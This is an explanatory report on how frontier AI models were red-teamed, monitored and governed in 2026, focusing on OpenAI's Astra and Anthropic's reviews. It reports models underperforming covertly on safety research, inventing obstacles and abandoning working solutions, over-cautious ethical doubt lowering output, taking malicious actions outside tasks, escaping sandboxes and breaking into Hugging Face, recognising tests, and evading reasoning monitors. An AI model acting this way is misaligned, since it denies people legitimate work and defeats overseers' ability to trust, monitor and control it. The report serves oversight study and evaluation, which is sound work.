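Some failures appear only during long use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model built to work on tasks for long periods. During limited use by staff, the model failed in ways that the pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

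Different teams also look for different things. OpenAI designed a test in which Astra faced extremely hard hacking problems and could cheat by attacking a neighbouring system. Astra never mounted a substantial attack on that system, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 55.4 per cent of runs. UK AISI gave Astra difficult simulated hacking problems with internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the task, including inventing fake identities to get harmful code into open-source projects. When UK AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the number fell to 2 of 500.

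OpenAI's result alone might lead a reader to conclude that Astra stays within bounds, while the 60 runs alone might lead to the opposite conclusion. Both results are credible, and OpenAI warns that its count of zero covers only two planted services in unusually hard challenges. Anthropic, which tested OpenAI's models in 2025 as part of an exchange, observed that no single team can explore all the useful tests. Some of its findings confirmed results OpenAI already had, so a second team doesn't always find something new.

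### Models that recognise a test

In UK AISI's test, Astra often wrote in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the 60 runs would be much weaker evidence of danger. UK AISI is still investigating, and notes that in earlier incidents other developers' models wrongly described real systems as simulated and then attacked them.

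The more common worry is that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6 per cent at maximum effort, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at high effort. These figures include only what a model writes down, so the true rates of test awareness could be higher. OpenAI says that when a model reasons about how a test is graded, testers can treat the test much like one whose questions the model saw during training. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed still more signs of test awareness, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

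One remedy is to make the test resemble ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last step of each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new one using simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra mentioned a possible test in 9.6 per cent of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol.

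This is better evidence than a clean result on an obvious trap. It still relies on a monitor that reads the models' reasoning, so it cannot rule out suspicions the models didn't write down. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model faking good behaviour could pass many of the safety tests OpenAI has published. That is true, but it also applies to almost any set of tests a model can recognise.

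### Covert underperformance

A capability test can also mislead if the model doesn't try. Researchers call this sandbagging when it is strategic, but a model can fail to try for other reasons.

In August 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed that Astra was doing poor work on safety research. The model abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project, an evaluation of sabotage by models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

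OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks, IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Both tasks in a pair used technically identical code, but the researchers changed names, comments and documentation so that one looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task looked like safety research, and about 16 per cent when it looked like capability work. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, according to passages thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

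OpenAI tried to find the cause by leaving out one group of runs after another:

| Runs included | Gap in completed items |
|---|---|
| All | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without stated decisions to hold back help | 4.7 points |
| Also without any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

So a monitor that looked for refusals and stated decisions would have missed more than three quarters of the gap. Ethical doubt seems to be involved, although it may also be more common on tasks that are harder for other reasons. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities in order to influence release decisions. The company considers excessive caution the most likely explanation, but it does not rule out motives that never appeared in the written reasoning.

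The test score is unreliable even if Astra's motive was innocent. If a release rule had required stronger safeguards at a hypothetical threshold of 12 per cent, Astra would have passed under one description of the task and failed under the other. Red-teaming itself often resembles the work that Astra did badly, so a developer that uses such a model to build attacks or write evaluations may get weak ones and not know it.

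Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would be harder still to detect. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to sandbag, could evade monitors designed to catch it. In a passage quoted by the news site Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

### Reasoning that testers cannot read

Testers have relied heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. It can show that a model scored low on purpose, or that it behaved well because it suspected a test. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how such oversight might become harder. By December, UK AISI had test results, reported by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Many of the properties that make it possible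 to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. The more a model can work out without doing so, the less testers have to read. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best of the models tested before it managed problems of about six minutes.

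Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI gave models a problem and an instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 1.7 per cent. When the instruction was to think about anything except the question, Astra in one case described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug by the window, then gave the right answer.

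UK AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with below 15 per cent for earlier models. The comparison needs care because Mythos refused to try in 64 per cent of its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of the total. UK AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

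Testers can recover some of what they have lost by reading reasoning and actions together. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage a copy of the company's systems, a sensitive monitor with access to everything caught almost every attempt. But actions are least informative about sandbagging, where a deliberate failure and a genuine one can look the same. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues expect written reasoning to become a weaker guide as models grow. Better pretraining improves the reasoning a model never writes down, and reinforcement learning can increase its control over what it does write. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) stresses that oversight matters more because developers cannot yet guarantee how their models will behave.

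### Expert answers and real help

All these weaknesses make a dangerous model look safe. Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, particularly when they measure the information it contains instead of what people can do with the model.

Gupta and colleagues measured separately how much an AI model helps people make an attack plan and how much it helps them improve one. They recruited people with a little relevant education, such as one college-level biology course but no biology degree, and asked them to plan attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. One group used ordinary internet search and another used an AI model. A third group planned with search on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

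By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions for several kinds of weapon, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement in people's plans only for radiological weapons. A rule requiring new safeguards whenever a model answered like an expert would have required them for several kinds of weapon, although the comparison between groups supported them only for radiological weapons.

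Those extra alarms weren't necessarily false. The study counted an improvement only if it was statistically significant, and a real improvement can miss that threshold when there are too few participants. An earlier RAND experiment with 15 teams planning biological attacks found no significant difference, but with so few teams, only a large effect would have been statistically significant. Treating "not significant" as "safe" is the same mistake as treating 300 failed attacks as proof that none can succeed. Specialists' estimates of whether a plan would work are also a closer measure of real harm than a quiz score, but nobody had to carry out the plans by making anything.

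### The charge that red-teaming is for show

Because red-teaming can miss a danger in so many ways, a critic can reasonably suspect that it serves mainly to reassure the public. The developer usually picks the tests, sets the budget, interprets the result and has a commercial reason not to search thoroughly. It can then advertise thousands of hours of testing and release a model it would have released anyway.

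Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence for this suspicion in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, although they don't make the charge themselves. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which open-ended red-teaming is best at finding. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful to companies internally than to outsiders trying to hold them to account. However, they graded only documents, and a company may test more or less thoroughly than it promises.

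The usual reply is that a noisy test can still be worth running. In the example above, the test missed a fifth of the dangerous models, and a third of its alarms were false. At $1 billion of harm, following it still saved $3.6 billion compared with the best policy that ignored it. Requiring red-teaming to prove safety sets a standard that no test of a complex system could meet.

This reply is right about tests that can change a decision. It doesn't apply to a developer that would release the model whatever the result, since even an excellent test would then have no effect on the release. The two cases are hard to tell apart while models keep passing, so a failure is more informative. OpenAI had one in 2026. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It cancelled the release after internal tests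 found that the model was better at complex tasks but less reliable in describing what it had done, and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised.

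## Who runs the tests, who reviews them and who decides

OpenAI itself decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. It had run the tests that went badly, and it would have earned the revenue from the release. Other frontier developers are in much the same position. Their employees design the tests or hire the people who do, and their executives decide what the results mean. Whether a bad result stops a model therefore depends on who hears about it and who can overrule whom.

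### OpenAI's chain of decision

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and may accept a risk that the group advised against. Leaders can also decide without the group, so the group cannot delay a release by withholding its advice.

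The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse them. A tester's warning can therefore stop a release against the chief executive's wishes, but only if it reaches the directors and they choose to act. At least one committee member, Christiano, seems unlikely to take such a warning lightly. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), speaking for himself and not for the board, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

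Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level until further safeguards bring the risk down. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why and what could invalidate that reasoning, so that a later reviewer can check it. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and it says only that it "may" ask outside experts for their opinion.

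*Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes two safety reviews that moved some of the decisions earlier, to the points where staff and then customers get access. The reviewers judge the model together with its protections. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it cannot yet be confident of how the model will behave. As the model gains access to more systems and people, OpenAI has to rely more on the model's own behaviour. According to The Insider, any research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety justification.

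The most senior levels of decision-making changed less. OpenAI writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions at each stage, with oversight from the board committee. A model can apparently pass a stage without either the group or the committee examining it closely.

### Anthropic's chain of decision

At Anthropic, specialists assess the risks and write a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who must agree on whether the assessment is good enough and whether plans for development or release can go ahead. Anthropic calls this decision the "ultimate determination".

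The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision after it is made. Their approval is needed only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose most of its directors, which gives them considerable long-term influence over the company, but the policy gives them no general veto over a model. The board could presumably order the chief executive to withdraw a model, but that would reverse a decision management had already made.

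The Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal authority than OpenAI's advisory group, because the officer approves decisions instead of commenting on them. The officer also carries out the policy, interprets it and receives reports of possible breaches. That is a lot to entrust to one employee, and the policy doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

### When the company grades its own test

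In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of its entry-level researchers. The model had done so well on most of the relevant tests that the results were no longer very informative. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). These employees probably understood the work better than any outsider could, but they were also judging their employer's product.

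A test result can be distorted without anyone lying. When the evidence is ambiguous, someone must decide how to word the question, whether "probably not" is good enough, and whether to test for another fortnight. People who want the model to pass can make each decision in its favour and believe they are being reasonable. The financial stakes are also high. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that by early November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest such offering ever.

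A company can also fail to notice a problem. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse, and accepted that the risk had been higher than it had thought. A blog post on the disclosure, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade". To its credit, Anthropic found and reported the gap itself, but for most of a year it had assumed in its assessments that its protection was better than it was.

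An outside testing firm such as Apollo or Gray Swan doesn't profit from a particular release, and it brings its own ideas about where to look. But it may still want the developer to hire it again, and the developer usually decides what it may test and for how long. METR avoids part of this problem by relying on donations and taking no payment for its evaluations. It still needs developers to give it access to their models and credits to run them, so a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating.

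### Government testers

Government institutes don't depend on developers for revenue. By May 2026 CAISI, the American centre, had testing agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 assessments. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign, in 2024, when the centre was called the US AI Safety Institute.

The agreements are voluntary and give CAISI no power to block a release. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was still arguing that the government should have that power. In a reply that thezvi reproduces, he recalls that the proposal was then at or beyond the limit of what people in politics would consider.

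CAISI can still influence a developer that wants its advice. Anthropic restructured its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak. But Moonshot remained free to publish the weights of Kimi K3 even after CAISI and UK AISI had reported that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks. The number of assessments is therefore a poor measure of control, because it doesn't show how many releases the assessments changed.

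### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Most outside testers examine a model, but an external reviewer can examine the developer's whole argument, including how it interpreted its tests and what it assumed about its safeguards. Anthropic sets out such an argument in its Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. For each main danger, it must present the evidence about its models and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

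The reports do not come out with each new model. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. If it concludes that a model it is using internally is significantly riskier, it has 30 days to publish the same kind of analysis. Much of what a reviewer reads therefore concerns decisions Anthropic has already made.

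External review is compulsory if the Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each declare that a report is redacted that heavily. At least 200 employees receive the full text and can complain if they think the public version omits too much.

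Reviewers must know how dangerous-capability tests can mislead. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there, and their organisation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic chooses them, but the Trust must approve the choice. They receive the report, with almost no redactions, within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may freely criticise the company's reasoning and conduct, provided they don't reveal confidential information.

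The rule about personal relationships is hard to follow because few people have the necessary expertise. Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board committee, was head of safety at CAISI until 2026 and still advises it. He is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). If OpenAI had Anthropic's rule, Cotra presumably could not review OpenAI.

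### METR's review of October 2026

Thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not asked for an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report, and thinks the Trust should at least ask for one next time. METR reviewed parts of the report anyway. On 20 October it published its assessment of the chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR examined whether Anthropic's models, which the company uses heavily in its own research, might sabotage that research in a way that made a later catastrophe more likely.

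Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report, and described the review as relatively lightweight. They did not have the wider access that Anthropic announced for METR that month. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither. METR did not change any of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

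Anthropic had rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) show that its case has several supports:

- The models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed.
- They probably don't have severe hidden misalignment.
- If they do, monitoring and other protections will probably limit the damage.

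If all three supports were sound, the risk could stay low even if one of them later failed. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it based this mainly on the first support and put much less weight on the other two. A model that can't sustain a long deception without making mistakes is not much of a threat, whatever its aims and however poor the monitoring. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

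METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but did not accept most of the argument for it, and this affects how long the conclusion will last. Limited capability is a safeguard only until Anthropic builds more capable models, which it is working to do, whereas better alignment or monitoring might also protect against the next model. The report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR's assessment appeared more than three months later.

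METR had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published chapter would have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way to find out.

### Vouching for evidence that nobody else can see

Companies can have good reasons to withhold such examples. Suppose a company publishes that its monitor caught nine of ten sabotage attempts but keeps the details of the tenth private. An attacker, or a future model trained on those details, might learn how to avoid the monitor. A reviewer who has seen the details can still tell readers whether the miss was trivial or serious without revealing them.

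This works best if the reviewer sees both versions. In an earlier pilot, METR (2025) reviewed redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, which let it compare what the public would read with what Anthropic knew.

Over about 11 weeks, METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. The researchers thought that help from AI was probably much of the reason. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to say when its findings depended significantly on missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

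The hidden evidence matters a lot here because, under Anthropic's policy, a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research is one sign that a model has crossed the threshold for being highly capable. METR's estimate comes close to that description, but METR also warned that the gain might be confined to well-specified tasks, which are easy to grade, whereas the policy refers to capabilities overall. In its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's opinion alone does not trigger the policy's duties, which depend on what Anthropic concludes.

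Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR. He acknowledged that it would also give away commercially valuable information. Both reasons may be genuine, but an outsider can't tell which one accounts for a particular redaction.

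The best argument against relying on a reviewer's verdict is in Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which she wrote in a personal capacity before the November assessment. She accepts that readers must trust an evaluator not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. If they do, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and companies can choose the friendly one. The November work partly supports her argument. METR's researchers disagreed about parts of it, and much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so a different team with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

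A reviewer's opinion is still useful. The public learned from the October review, not from Anthropic's own publication, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked. But METR can offer only an informed opinion, and its value depends heavily on how free METR is to publish an unfavorable one.

### Who lets the reviewers in

METR now works on better terms than it had for the misalignment review. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic gave up its veto over their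 findings but can still require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly object to these without revealing what they cover.

Other reviewers have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons at the lowest of three levels of access, where reviewers need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is more likely to approve a favourable review than a damning one, which makes reviews published under this arrangement less reassuring. Reviewers at the intermediate level get more information and can publish without approval.

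Reuters reported earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has since promised access similar to what METR has at Anthropic, and that six companies have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Both involve daily access, but a bank can't choose its examiners or send them home, whereas Mother Jones points out that METR's access is at the companies' discretion. METR can't stop a release, though it can embarrass Anthropic and may well notice a problem that the company's own staff have missed.

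### Dissent inside the company, and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees often know about a problem before any reviewer does. Anthropic's policy lets them report possible breaches anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't work for that officer. A complaint about the officer must go to at least one board member. The company promises to investigate, to protect staff from retaliation and to report to the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements (in which people agree not to criticise a company) to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public.

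Such promises are hard to judge until an employee and the company are in dispute. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

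The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Without the investigation's evidence, outsiders can't say who is right. Any company that shows an evaluator its secrets needs rules about how staff share them, and people who work on safety can break those rules too. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could lead other employees who aren't sure what they're allowed to share to tell evaluators less. That same week David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned. In a passage thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued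 that companies were not nearly careful enough and that culture needed as much attention as specific rules or laws. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. On 14 October, five days after OpenAI announced the dismissals, METR proposed that all developers let evaluators interview employees in private.

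## What developers did when results crossed a threshold

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have had to decide what to do with models that their staff could not declare safe. There is enough public information about five cases to compare what each company had promised with what it did, and to judge whether it would have acted the same way without a written policy.

### Claude Opus 4

In February 2025, three months before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help someone make a biological weapon. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, describes how Amodei postponed the launch even though rivals were hurrying out their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of further tests, the team concluded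 that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. The delay lasted about a week, and Amodei called it painful.

Tests did not settle whether Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use weapons of mass destruction, which was the relevant threshold. The policy then in force required Anthropic to treat a model with ambiguous results as though it had crossed the threshold, so the company released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with the ASL-3 safeguards active.

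Anthropic announced no delay, and it could act quickly because it had started early. In October 2024, Anthropic had published a plan for these safeguards with four layers:

- vetting for customers who needed looser limits
- filters that read prompts and answers in real time
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a better model
- a procedure for finding and patching jailbreaks

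The plan was explicitly non-binding, but seven months later Anthropic had safeguards ready. Karnofsky had hoped commitments would work this way, getting companies to build protections before they needed them.

The policy was probably the main reason Anthropic strengthened its safeguards before the release. Without it, the easiest response to an unclear result would have been to release the model with the old safeguards and keep testing. But Anthropic had also made the policy easier to satisfy by narrowing the ASL-3 security standard eight days before the release. According to Infobae, if the safeguards had not been ready, Anthropic would have had to take temporary measures such as deliberately weakening the model or postponing the launch. They were ready, so the case gives little evidence about whether the company would have kept a finished product off the market for months because its policy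 required it.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In 2026 Anthropic withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, although its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but the policy had no formal threshold for hacking. In April Anthropic offered the model to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could use it to strengthen their own defences. Parameter, a news site, puts the number at about 40 large corporations, and The Slop, another site, at roughly 50 organisations.

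A restricted release like this mainly gives defenders a head start. The ability that lets a software company find and fix a flaw also lets a criminal find and exploit it, so it matters who gets the model first. The value of that head start depends on how soon attackers get a comparable model. Parameter reports that the director of Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre told a parliamentary hearing on 14 April to expect hostile groups to have models as capable as Mythos before the end of the year. If he was right, defenders had about eight months, however long Anthropic delayed a wider release.

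Tech Trenches quotes an October post on X in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By those dates, the model spent about two months inside Anthropic and then about two more with selected organisations. By November the company was updating the model routinely, and it released Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 on the same day.

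The decision to hold Mythos was discretionary. Earlier in April, Anthropic had confirmed in its policy that it could still pause when no rule required it to. The hold is the best evidence so far that a developer will sometimes use that freedom even when doing so puts it at a real disadvantage. It also lasted far longer than the one-week delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company's testing rules had prompted.

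Anthropic had no threshold for hacking, so outsiders had no standard to hold it to. The company had not specified in advance what would make a model too dangerous for general release, who should get access first, or what had to change before everyone else could use it. It could have released Mythos to the public in April without breaking its policy. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether Anthropic ended the hold in June because its safeguards had become good enough or because waiting had become too expensive.

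Some competitors doubted its motives. The Slop reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman compared the restriction to building a bomb and then selling people a bomb shelter. About three weeks later, he announced that OpenAI would restrict its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted defenders.

### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI's decisions about Astra are harder to interpret because an accident and an alarming test result came within weeks of each other, and the company dealt with both at once.

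In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its data-processing systems about a week before OpenAI announced, on 21 July, that its models were responsible. The models had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers.

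OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the attack. That is plausible but not very reassuring about testing, because testers have to remove a model's protections to measure its capabilities, and a capable model is then more dangerous to outsiders than it will be after release. OpenAI had also missed earlier signs of trouble. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the company had for months trained models with access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the break-in.

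OpenAI then paused some parts of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, although Astra was not involved in the attack. It used the time to isolate its research systems, expand its monitoring and raise the standard of behaviour it required during training.

The dates suggest that OpenAI paused this training because of the breach, which was an accident, and not because of its finding about Astra. The company described the pause and the finding together publicly on 18 August. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), published on 30 July, had already reported Altman's statement that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. The company concluded that Astra might have reached a capability threshold a week after that article was published.

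### The finding that Astra might be Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. A model can reach the Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws on its own, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

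Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It also encrypted saved copies of the model and extended monitoring, previously required only for training and evaluation, to every use of Astra with tools. Before employees could use an Astra model as a coding agent, the model had to pass a set of alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use.

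Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested the Astra delay might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. It may be the first such delay in development, but Anthropic had already delayed a release for the same reason.

The monitoring used a lot of computing power, although the amount varied widely between tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstated the estimated 20 per cent overhead by describing it as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. If monitored models use half of a cluster's capacity, monitoring them takes another tenth of the cluster, leaving the rest for other work. Even so, the overhead is ongoing, whereas a pause is temporary. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on directly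 to customers.

OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, three weeks after the finding. It continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

### The grounds for releasing Astra

More testing made Astra look more dangerous. The model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI put together a new set of 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and while doing so found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

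Specialists then tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a malicious file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

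OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was too weak to be dangerous, so it had to show that its safeguards were good enough. Its framework allows a release if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI judged that they did. It gave evidence on both misuse by attackers and harmful actions by the model itself.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Filters outside the model were meant to catch many of the requests that Astra did not refuse, and OpenAI gave accounts that looked risky a version that refused more. It also limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to follow with a wider programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue. The ordinary version went first to a limited set of organisations. According to Axios' *"Welcome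 to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were due to get it within days.

To assess the model's own behaviour, OpenAI relied partly on its test of whether a model given an almost impossible hacking task would attack a neighbouring system. Sol often did, but Astra never did. In another test, an automated reviewer blocked an action, and the model could stop, find a safer method or try to get round the reviewer. Astra never tried to get round it. OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, so that it could stop a task if the model appeared to be doing something unauthorised.

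Monitoring was the weakest part of this argument. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose, the monitors missed it, and the model could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI answered that these failures came from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra was otherwise less likely than Sol to break safety rules. This answer is fair if Astra's good behaviour in the other tests carries over to ordinary use, but monitoring was supposed to provide protection in case it didn't.

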